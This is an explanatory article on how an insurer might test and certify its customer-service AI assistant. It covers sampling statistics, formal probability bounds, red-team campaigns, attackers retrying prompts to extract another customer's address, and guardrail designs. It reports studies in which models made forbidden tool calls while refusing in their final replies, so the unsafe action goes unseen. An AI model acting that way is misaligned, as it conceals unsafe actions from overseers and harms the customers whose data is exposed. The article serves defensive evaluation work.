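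Correlations that high do occur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule, and the correlation ρ averages 0.896 across 30 models. As a result, the whole benchmark gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. The margin of error around a 75% score is 7.5 points, rather than the 1.2 points it would be if every question were independent, and this is too wide to separate the three leading models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the same kind of correction for correlation raises the number of questions needed to tell two models apart from 432 to 13,621.

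Attack benchmarks have the same problem because their designers often write many versions of an attack that works. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used software to group prompts with similar meanings within four sets of attacks. They found that the usual method overstated the number of independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their own method counts each group as a single test, which counts too few independent tests if a model handles some versions of an attack better than others.

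The effective sample size is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact formula as if it were an actual count of tests. A clean test also cannot be used to estimate ρ, because every result is the same. The insurer would have to estimate ρ from an earlier test with some failures, or assume a high value.

A better solution is to draw questions at random from real correspondence. If hundreds of policyholders ask about burst pipes, the sample should contain many similar questions, and the rule of three still holds. However, the insurer has to draw from the whole year, because three thousand letters from the week after a storm would be one large group of similar questions.

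### Picking the best checkpoint

A fine-tuning run produces several checkpoints, and the insurer will want to release the best one. Suppose the insurer tests ten checkpoints on the same 2,995 questions, and all ten have a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of a clean result. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one clean result would be 40%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to fail on the same questions, so the real figure is lower, but still above the 5% stated in the certificate.

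Small tests can greatly overstate an improvement when the same questions are used to choose changes and to measure their benefit. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines software that repeatedly proposes changes to a system and keeps those that score well. On the questions used to choose the changes, the measured improvement was too high by an average of 10.8 points with 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

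*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examines runs that each produced between 10 and 31 checkpoints. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. But in 60 runs on mathematics, the checkpoint that scored best on about 300 held-out questions was no more accurate on new questions than the last checkpoint, within the margin of error. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, a common practice, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with keeping the last one. The study measured accuracy rather than safety, but it suggests that the insurer has little to gain from an elaborate comparison of checkpoints.

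The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and then test it once on a fresh set. After any repair, the insurer needs another fresh set. Comparing checkpoints takes more tests than certifying one. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one.

### One answer to each question

The assistant's answers vary, so it may pass a test question on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A grader classed each answer as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different tries. The average was 24.9%, and it fell to 17.8% or 11.4% when partial help was merged with one of the other two verdicts,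 depending on which. Some of the remaining changes came from the grader, which occasionally gave identical answers different verdicts.

For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority verdict of all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases, so Larsen recommends several answers per request. But a certificate should not rely on the majority verdict. If the assistant refuses a request for someone's address 15 times and provides the address five times, the majority verdict is a refusal, even though a quarter of the people who ask get the address.

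Broadwater measures the failure rate directly by sending each of 90 prompts to a model 100 times at temperature 0. With three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 on safety and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences between models.

The number of answers can't fully explain this gap, because averaging over three answers instead of 100 adds noise but doesn't systematically raise the average. Another difference is that the score gives half marks to a reply that neither refuses nor causes clear harm, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. But scoring the 100-answer results by the three-answer test's rule gives 0.876 and 0.924, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

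One answer per question is usually the best use of a fixed budget for estimating an overall failure rate. A policyholder asks one question and gets one answer, and a test matches this exactly if it samples both the question and the answer at random, using the deployment's temperature. Repeated answers to one question form a group like the 25 rewordings, and however many the insurer collects, they are worth at most 1/ρ independent tests. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that when models graded answers on one benchmark, ten verdicts on the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

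Repeating a prompt is valuable for a few questions where any failure would be serious, such as a message from someone who mentions suicide. The insurer then has to report how it counted failures. Kaur discusses a case in which Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four failures among 328 prompts, although Anthropic had sampled five answers to each. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a failure, but not the share of answers that failed, which is the rate a user would experience.

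### People who try again

These calculations all assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them and can repeat whatever nearly worked. If a request for another customer's address succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a program that sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone could therefore probably get the address in an evening, even if the insurer's certificate correctly states a failure rate of 0.1%.

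Larsen estimated how many attempts it takes to get a model to comply with a request. Among the 454 combinations of model and request in which at least one of 20 answers complied, the median expected number of attempts was two. That figure leaves out the other combinations, about 87% of the total, in which the model never complied, so most requests were much harder to get through. It also covers only plain requests, and someone who rewords them after each refusal may do better.

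The insurer can bound the success rate of attacks by treating each red-team campaign as one test. If 59 independent campaigns all fail to extract an address, the insurer can be 95% confident that such campaigns succeed at most 5% of the time. The bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools. Even a 5% success rate could mean many leaks if hundreds of people try.

### The insurer's three failures

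Sampling can bound the rate of wrong statements about cover at a reasonable cost. The insurer tolerates up to 1 in 1,000, has years of real questions to draw from and can check each answer against the policy wording. If two claims handlers each spent two minutes on each answer, checking 3,000 answers would take 200 hours. The larger test that allows 12 errors would take about 1,300 hours, which is expensive but affordable for an insurer that handles millions of conversations a year.

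Dangerous advice to people in distress is harder to bound because the insurer needs a much lower rate. With 20 of these conversations a day, testing them separately would take 299 clean tests to put an upper limit of one case every five days on dangerous advice. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen conversations would take about 150,000 tests. That limit still allows 73 cases a year. Lowering it to one a year would take clean tests on about 22,000 different conversations, each read by someone with crisis training. A few hundred tests can rule out an assistant that often gives dangerous advice, but they can't show that such advice is rare enough.

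The insurer can't realistically run enough tests to show that data leaks are rare. Supporting a limit of one leak a year would take about 11 million clean conversations, or three years of its traffic. An automated search could handle the grading by checking replies for planted records, but ordinary conversations contain few of the attempts most likely to cause a leak. The insurer would have to support any claim about leaks mainly with other evidence, such as proof that the software can't retrieve records belonging to anyone except the logged-in customer.

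## Can a mathematical guarantee replace testing?

Sampling can't show that very rare failures are rare enough, so a proof that covered every reply the assistant could give would be valuable. The most direct proof would check the replies one by one, but there are far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁷⁵ different replies of 16 tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. The number depends only on the vocabulary and the length of the reply, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), so a smaller model is no easier to check this way.

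Nearly all possible replies are gibberish that the model will never write. Researchers therefore try to prove limits on the probability of a bad reply without listing every reply.

### One prompt, a distribution of prompts or every prompt

A per-prompt guarantee covers one exact input. The insurer might prove that its assistant answers "What is the excess on my home policy?" wrongly at most 1% of the time, but the proof does not cover the same question worded differently.

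A distributional guarantee covers prompts drawn at random from a stated source, such as last year's correspondence. The sampling bounds from clean tests are of this kind. The assistant can meet such a bound and still fail every time on a prompt that is rare enough.

An adversarial guarantee covers every possible prompt, including those an attacker designs. If x is the prompt and ε is the permitted failure rate, the three claims are:

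- per-prompt: P(bad reply | x) ≤ ε for one prompt x
- distributional: P(bad reply) ≤ ε when x is drawn from a stated distribution
- adversarial: P(bad reply | x) ≤ ε for every x

The insurer would most like an adversarial guarantee, because people trying to get another customer's data choose their own prompts. One method provides such a guarantee for language models, but only under a narrow definition of a bad reply.

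### A guarantee against off-topic replies

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, set out to keep assistants with a narrow job, such as customer support, on their subject. Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model, L, writes the reply. A much smaller guide model, G, has learned only from text on the permitted subject. The guide never sees the customer's message. It calculates how probable the reply would be as a piece of writing on that subject, and the system accepts a reply y of N tokens only if

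log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ kN

The operator chooses the threshold k. If a reply fails the check, L generates another, up to T replies in total. If none passes, the system refuses to answer.

Suppose k is 5 and each reply has 20 tokens. In a reply about burst pipes, L gives each token a probability of 1/2 and the guide gives it 1/4. The ratio is 2 per token, or one bit, which is under the threshold. In a reply about committing tax fraud, L also gives each token 1/2, but the guide gives it only 1/1,024. The ratio is 512 per token, or nine bits, so the system rejects the reply.

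An attacker might look for a prompt that brings the ratio for the tax-fraud reply below the threshold. The guide's probability is fixed, so the ratio can fall only if L becomes less likely to write the reply. By the time it passes the check, L would write it at most once in about 10³⁰ attempts. The general bound is

P(system gives reply y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The right-hand side does not contain x, so no prompt can raise it. For the reply about burst pipes, the formula gives a number above 1, so it does not limit a useful answer.

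Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million weights. In all three tests, when k was set so that the system refused 10% of on-topic replies, 95% of off-topic replies had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

Any particular long text is improbable, so that figure is less impressive than it looks. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 1/2 will produce that exact reply about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A fairer measure is the ratio of the bound to L's probability of writing the same reply to an ordinary prompt. For the median off-topic reply in the medical test, the bound was about 10²⁴ times lower than L's probability.

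For a domain certificate, the operator sets one limit, ε, that the bound for every forbidden reply must meet. Nobody can list all the forbidden replies, so Emde and colleagues checked the limit on a finite set of off-topic ones. The guarantee covers every prompt, but its value of ε comes from a sample of replies.

Stricter limits cause more refusals. At a limit of 10⁻⁵, the medical system rejected 15% of on-topic replies. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% when the correct answer also had to pass the check at 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. If the insurer's assistant refused 15% of its 10,000 daily conversations, clerks would have to handle 1,500 more a day. Allowing L more attempts reduces refusals, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

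The limit also applies to each forbidden reply separately. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ each, 100,000 forbidden replies could have a total probability of up to 100%, and there are far more than 100,000 ways to word a plan for tax fraud. Most of them probably have much lower bounds, but the certificate doesn't establish this. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year, but their arithmetic works only for one particular reply, not for the whole category.

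### On topic and wrong

Emde and colleagues accept that the guide will usually fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For example, "Your policy covers burst pipes" and "Your policy does not cover burst pipes" both belong in an insurer's letters. The guide also cannot identify whose address a reply contains, and advice to go back into a burnt house to photograph the contents might resemble any other letter about evidence for a claim. Domain certification would therefore do little about the insurer's three failures.

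An off-topic exchange can pass because the guide evaluates only the reply. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot could properly answer "Once a year" when asked how often to file a return. If it gave the same answer when asked how often to shower, the guide would accept it. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would give the guide more to evaluate.

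The check could also block replies that the insurer wants. A good reply to someone who mentions suicide looks nothing like a letter about a claim, so the guide may assign it a low probability and the customer may get a refusal. The insurer could include such replies in the guide's training text, but it would have to do so deliberately.

VALID is better suited to stopping people from using the assistant as a free general-purpose chatbot or getting it to write criminal instructions under the insurer's name. A guarantee against these risks is useful to a company, but the insurer would be wrong to present it as evidence that the assistant's statements about cover are correct.

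### Searching the tree of likely replies

Checking whether a reply is true or harmless requires a rule based on its content. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a rule, called an oracle, and calculates the probability that a model's reply to one prompt will satisfy it. The oracle can be a text search, a program or another model, as long as it always gives the same result for the same reply.

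BEAVER treats the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. At each step, it takes the most probable branch it has not yet processed. If that branch ends in a finished reply, the oracle grades it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.

Suppose the correct excess is £350. After a few steps, BEAVER has found that the assistant replies "£350" with probability 80% and "£250" with probability 5%. The remaining 15% lies on branches it hasn't finished, so the probability of a correct reply is between 80% and 95%. Further steps settle another 12 percentage points, 11 of them correct and one wrong, which narrows the range to between 91% and 94%. The range is valid whenever the search stops, and it needs no confidence level because BEAVER adds up the model's actual probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other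 search order settles every branch above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with between 4 billion and 70 billion weights. They limited replies to 16 tokens in a test for leaked email addresses and to 32 tokens in tests for insecure code and toxic language. The table shows the toxicity results for 300 prompts, which combined requests likely to draw toxic text with instructions meant to break the model's safeguards. They called a prompt safe if the probability of a non-toxic reply was at least 90%, and risky otherwise.

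| Model | Average bounds on non-toxic replies | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4% to 90.8% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.6% to 78.6% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4% to 39.4% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1% to 31.7% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2% to 23.7% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The bounds show that four of the models are very unreliable under these attacks, but they are much too wide for the insurer. Even a "safe" prompt may draw a toxic reply one time in ten, which is 100 times the insurer's limit for wrong statements about cover. The lower and upper bounds are on average more than 20 percentage points apart, and proving a failure rate below 0.1% would require a gap smaller than 0.1 points. To save memory, the search also drops roughly the least likely 1% of next tokens at each step and counts them as unresolved, and this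 unresolved share alone can exceed the insurer's limit.

Harmless variety in wording widens the gap. Suppose a reply has ten places where the model is equally likely to choose any of three phrases. This gives 59,049 versions, each with a probability of about 0.002%. In their toxicity test, Wadhwa and colleagues stopped expanding branches whose probability fell below 0.1%. With that cutoff, BEAVER would stop before reaching the end of any version, so it would report that the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0% and 100%, even if all 59,049 versions were acceptable. BEAVER is therefore most useful for short replies with few likely wordings, whereas a typical letter from an insurer is long and can be worded in many ways.

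On toxicity, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a rival method based on sampling. This comparison overstates BEAVER's advantage, because the rival also had to avoid any statistical error. It added up the probabilities of the distinct replies it had drawn and ignored repeats. Ordinary sampling would do much better. The budget of 2,500 runs allows about 78 replies of 32 tokens, and if 55 of those were toxic, the exact statistical bound would put the failure rate above about 60% at 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantages over ordinary sampling are that it removes the remaining 5% risk of error and gives the same answer every time.

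The check also takes little computing time. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, using one graphics processor for most of the models. At that rate, the insurer could check 3,000 short-answer questions in about four hours. BEAVER needs the probability of each next token, which the insurer can get from its open-weight model but a customer of a hosted model usually can't.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering are harder to check because the reasoning is too long to search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled pieces of reasoning from two such models and bounded the answer that followed each. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. An assessor who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

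### Proving that a failure is possible

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful replies. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to a prompt and average the model's internal state over each group. The difference between the averages points roughly from harmless replies towards harmful ones. The search then favours branches that are probable and close to this direction. Whenever it reaches a harmful reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total.

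The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, even if the harmful direction is wrong, because a wrong direction only makes the search miss more harm. But the unsearched branches could contain any amount of further harm, so this method can prove a model unsafe but never safe. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the method and found that, on the same budget, it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did.

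Nazeri and colleagues tested Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B on prompts such as a request for advice on robbing a bank. Most of their searches, which used 1,000 tokens each, found some harmful output and gave lower bounds on the failure rate between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found none and gave upper bounds between about 4% and 28%. Together, the two methods leave a very wide range of possible failure rates.

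A lower bound above zero is also weak grounds for rejecting a model. At the highest rate found, about 1 in 750,000, the insurer would expect one harmful reply every 75 days if all 10,000 of its daily conversations used that one prompt. At 10⁻³⁴ it would never see one, yet a certificate that promised zero probability of harm would be false at either rate.

The results also depend heavily on the temperature setting. For Phi-4, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 increased one lower bound from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴. A guarantee calculated at one temperature does not apply to a deployment that uses another.

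### From single prompts to a distribution

When the prompts are a random sample, per-prompt results can support a claim about the whole distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval from the share of sampled prompts that BEAVER had proved risky. In the privacy test, the models had to complete a list of names and email addresses from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal emails are public. For each model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the attack prompts in their distribution had a more than 10% chance of producing an address from the collection. Undecided prompts counted as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

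This kind of guarantee requires an exact description of the distribution. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing one. The programmer lists the elements of a situation and the links between them as a graph. For the insurer, the elements might be a type of policy, a cause of damage and a complication such as an empty home. The program picks elements at random, fills in a template to make a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the reply to a judge. Lumos repeats this process and calculates a statistical interval from the results.

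Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. When Qwen2-VL was asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy was 78% to 88% in good weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Each interval came from 200 samples.

In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER. A Lumos program generated 50 attack prompts for each of ten Enron examples, and BEAVER bounded the probability that the model would not reveal an address. The average bounds were 39% to 90% for Llama 3.2 3B and 52% to 76% for Qwen3-4B. When they instead sampled one reply to each prompt, they got an interval of 94% to 99% for both models.

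The two results for Qwen can both be true because the sampled replies used the models' default settings for choosing words, whereas BEAVER covered everything the model could write at temperature 1. If the insurer uses the defaults, the sampled result is more relevant, although BEAVER's method is more rigorous.

### Is the written property the right one?

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove something about a written rule, which may differ from what people mean by safety. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's answers in the rain as unsafe, but in the failure they show, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. That answer was wrong under their rule, but it was over-cautious rather than dangerous. Nazeri and colleagues, in three of their four experiments, counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so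 even a refusal that mentioned one would count.

The privacy rule has a similar weakness. Each prompt Wadhwa and colleagues used included five names with email addresses from the same domain as the target address. A model could sometimes work out the target address from the pattern, and the rule would count that guess as a leak.

A mistaken oracle can also miss real failures. If the insurer's grader accepts last year's excess as correct, BEAVER could prove that 99.9% of replies satisfy the grader even if the assistant gives the wrong figure to everyone who asks. The proof would be sound but would not reveal the error, so the insurer would learn of it from customers.

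Wadhwa and colleagues reply that benchmarks and red teams rely on the same oracles, so unreliable oracles undermine every kind of assessment. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on the judge's accuracy, and they treat better judges as a separate research problem. This shared dependence answers the charge that formal methods are worse than testing, but people still have to check the judge even when there is a proof.

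The better defence is that these methods make their assumptions explicit. An outside auditor could read the insurer's Lumos program and notice that it includes no questions about empty homes. The auditor could then add the missing case, run BEAVER on the same weights and get bounds that others can reproduce. Such a gap is much harder to find in a folder of 3,000 test questions. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish such results with each model, so that a company adopting the model can recompute them for the prompts it expects.

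But an explicit distribution can still be unrealistic, because a program that fills in templates produces only questions its author thought of. The insurer should therefore estimate its everyday error rate from real questions and use Lumos for situations that are rare in its archive, such as new kinds of attack.

BEAVER could help with the few questions that have a short answer and an exact rule for checking it. The insurer could prove, for each of its policies, how likely the assistant is to state the wrong excess in reply to a standard question. A search for planted customer records would work the same way, but it would miss an address that the assistant spelled backwards at an attacker's request. Nobody has a rule that a program can reliably apply to a long letter about whether a claim is valid, so the insurer still needs claims handlers to read a sample of the replies.

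## Is safety a property of the model or of the application?

Even a perfect grader could not judge some replies by their wording alone. If the assistant tells a policyholder that the address on her file is 14 Mill Lane, it has answered an ordinary question, but the same reply to a former husband she is hiding from may put her life at risk. Whether the reply is safe depends on who is asking, which the model often can't determine.

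### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that in most cases of misuse, whether an output is harmful depends on context the model lacks. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as many legitimate emails do. The harm is in the file, which the model doesn't have access to, so a developer could keep the model from helping with phishing only by making it refuse to write emails. They make a similar argument about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work.

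They conclude that red teams should find out what new things attackers can do with current models, so that others can prepare. Red teams shouldn't ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Outsiders should lead this work, since a developer has little reason to look for a misuse it can't fix. The defences would mostly sit outside the model, like the scanners that already catch phishing emails. Providers can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more than any single request. The insurer could do the same, because someone who asks for five customers' addresses in an hour looks suspicious even if each message seems reasonable.

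The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice. The insurer's wrong statements about cover are closer to bad advice than to phishing. But whether a statement about cover is wrong also depends on context, since "your policy covers burst pipes" is true for some customers and false for others.

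### Hazards that travel with the weights

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, draw a related distinction. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns hazards that don't depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

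Every application built on a foundation model starts with that model's hazards. If the model tends to deceive people, filters may not help because a good lie looks like a true answer. In *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) call for hard limits on what models can do that hold even when someone tries to get around them. They would apply these limits through the training data, the weights or the surrounding system. If the model's weights are open, people can avoid limits in the surrounding system by running the weights without it.

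A test that finds such a hazard can therefore rule out a model for any application the insurer has in mind. But a clean result isn't enough to approve the model, because its effects also depend on the instructions, documents, tools and permissions the insurer adds.

### Instructions, tools and permissions

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how instructions affected six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields and tried to make them fetch protected data. The standing instructions ended with a warning to check that each action was authorised, with encouragement to use the tools freely, or with neither. Changing only this ending moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

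In 219 runs with the cautious ending, a model made the forbidden call and then refused in its final reply. A grader that read only the reply would have passed all of them.

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat can also act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put 384 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The table breaks this percentage down by the instructions the model received.

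| Model | Neutral instructions | Cautious instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 39 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 11 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25 | 3 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 25 | 23 | 49 |
| Command R 7B | 8 | 4 | 18 |

The cautious wording almost solved the problem for Gemma but barely affected Mistral, so the insurer can't assume that a warning that worked on one model will work on another. Command R's low figures are misleading because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the difference between chat and tool use may come from how the requests were worded, because only those in the tool tests named specific tools.

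Permissions don't rely on the model's judgement. In some runs, Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls as often as before, but all six leaked less. If the insurer's database returns only the logged-in customer's records, the model can't fetch someone else's address even if it tries. A test of the model would count that attempt as a failure, but a test of the application would not. A certificate about leaks should be based on the application test, but the insurer can use the model test to see how often it relies on the database to block a bad request.

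### Retrieved documents and filters

In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a four-stage system around a small language model. It screens the message, classifies the request, retrieves documents and checks the reply before sending it. When they kept every component but stopped passing the retrieved documents to the final check, the share of correct decisions about whether to release a reply fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

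An inspector with a list of components would have seen no difference between the two versions. The insurer could make the same mistake if it gave the model updated policy documents in April but left the March edition in the filter. The filter might then block correct replies and pass outdated ones.

Safety also depends on the order of the checks. SAFESHIELD's first stage immediately admits any message that matches a list of harmless patterns, even one its attack detector would have flagged. This reduces unnecessary refusals, but an attacker who learned the patterns could use them to get past the detector.

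### Language

The insurer's policyholders may write in a language that nobody tested. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 medical questions in English and Hausa, a language spoken by tens of millions of people in West Africa. They gave the questions to six models. Five were small models that can run on local hardware, two of which were medically fine-tuned, and the sixth was a leading commercial model. Two Hausa speakers scored each answer against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful.

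The local models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the commercial model scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. One medical model timed out on most of the Hausa questions, and Llama 3.1 answered several of them in Swahili. The medical models did no better in Hausa than general models of similar size, and often did worse.

With only 128 answers, the study is too small to rank the models or estimate a failure rate. The raters had no clinical training and often disagreed about which answers were harmful. They first labeled 38% of the local models' Hausa answers as harmful, and a later rule for settling disagreements reduced this to 25%. Both figures are well above the 5% in English, and the second rater, working separately, found the same gap between the local and commercial models.

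Oladimeji and colleagues tested only compressed versions of the five local models, not the originals. Compression may have made the models' Hausa worse, but compression alone can't explain the drop, because the same models did well in English.

The insurer's draft certificate covers only questions in English. If the assistant also answers questions in Polish, the certified limit on errors doesn't apply to those answers. The application would have to detect messages in other languages and pass them to a clerk, and the insurer would need to test that step too.

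### Compression

Organisations often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision. A 4-bit version rounds every weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Engineers may therefore release different weights from the ones they tested.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their compressed versions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of attack prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious in general rather than better at spotting harm. In a different test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, and Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful continuations rose after compression from 18.0% to 24.2%.

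Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random changes of the same size, which had almost no effect on average. The direction of the change in behaviour therefore depends on exactly how the software rounds the weights. Another common 4-bit format changed neither model noticeably. The 8-bit versions kept their overall rates, although the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual requests.

Ordinary quality checks may miss the damage compression does to a model's safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports that nine of 45 compressed versions kept or improved their text-quality scores while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. All were versions of small models, and other models did the grading. Similarly, *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, compressed to 4 bits,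 kept nearly all its accuracy on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell by about a sixth.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also be misleading. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), 6.9% of Gemma-7B's answers to an English attack benchmark were unsafe at full precision. One compressed version gave no unsafe answers, because 99.8% of its answers were invalid. In four other formats, the rates of safe and unsafe answers were both within one percentage point of the original's. The insurer can't predict the effect of compression from the number of bits, so it has to test the compressed file it will run.

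### How layers combine

Suppose the insurer adds three guardrails, each of which misses 10% of bad replies. If their errors are independent, all three will miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad replies. But if 5% of bad replies are in Polish and all three guardrails understand only English, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. A fourth English-only guardrail would hardly lower it.

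If the model writes a bad reply in 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, it produces 100 bad replies a day. Independent guardrails would let one through every ten days, while guardrails with the shared blind spot would let through about five a day. Each guardrail misses 10% of bad replies in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

The insurer has to run all three guardrails on the same bad replies and count the replies that all three miss. If none gets past all three, a random sample of 59 bad replies supports an upper limit of 5% on the combined miss rate, and a sample of 2,995 supports a limit of 0.1%. Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same replies. For example, a program that compares the customer number on a retrieved record with the one on the login works equally well in any language.

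Layers can also depend on each other in sequence, so that every one has to work. The retrieval software has to find the right passage, the model has to read it correctly, and the filter has to leave the exclusion clause in the reply. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose certifying such systems with a contract for each layer. The contract states what the layer assumes about its input and how likely its output is to have a stated property. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the three layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

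P(all three succeed) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds 99% of the time, the system succeeds at least 97% of the time, however their failures are related. Correlation helps, because if the layers always fail together, the system succeeds 99% of the time. A second formula in the paper takes the 97% and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. When the layers always fail together, this gives 100%, which is more than the actual 99%, so the formula isn't a valid lower bound.

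The exact probability is a product:

P(all three succeed) = p₁ × p(2 succeeds | 1 succeeds) × p(3 succeeds | 1 and 2 succeed)

Someone has to estimate these conditional probabilities from records of the system running. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsolved, partly because standard formulas require independent steps and each step here depends on earlier ones. They illustrate the method with invented estimates for a care robot. Their claim that three layers are always necessary suits a robot better than the insurer's assistant, because their third layer controls physical movement.

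Contracts would not save the insurer much testing. To guarantee an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000 by testing its three layers separately, it would need to show that each layer's failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000, which takes about 9,000 clean tests per layer. Testing the whole application takes 2,995 clean tests. Contracts would be more useful for finding the faulty layer after a failure.

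A new model also invalidates the estimates. Bensalem and colleagues note that the contracts keep their structure when someone updates or replaces the model, but that the probabilities must be estimated again from new data. A filter that caught 95% of checkpoint 7's mistakes may catch far fewer of checkpoint 8's if checkpoint 8 makes different kinds of mistakes.

### What the insurer's certificate has to name

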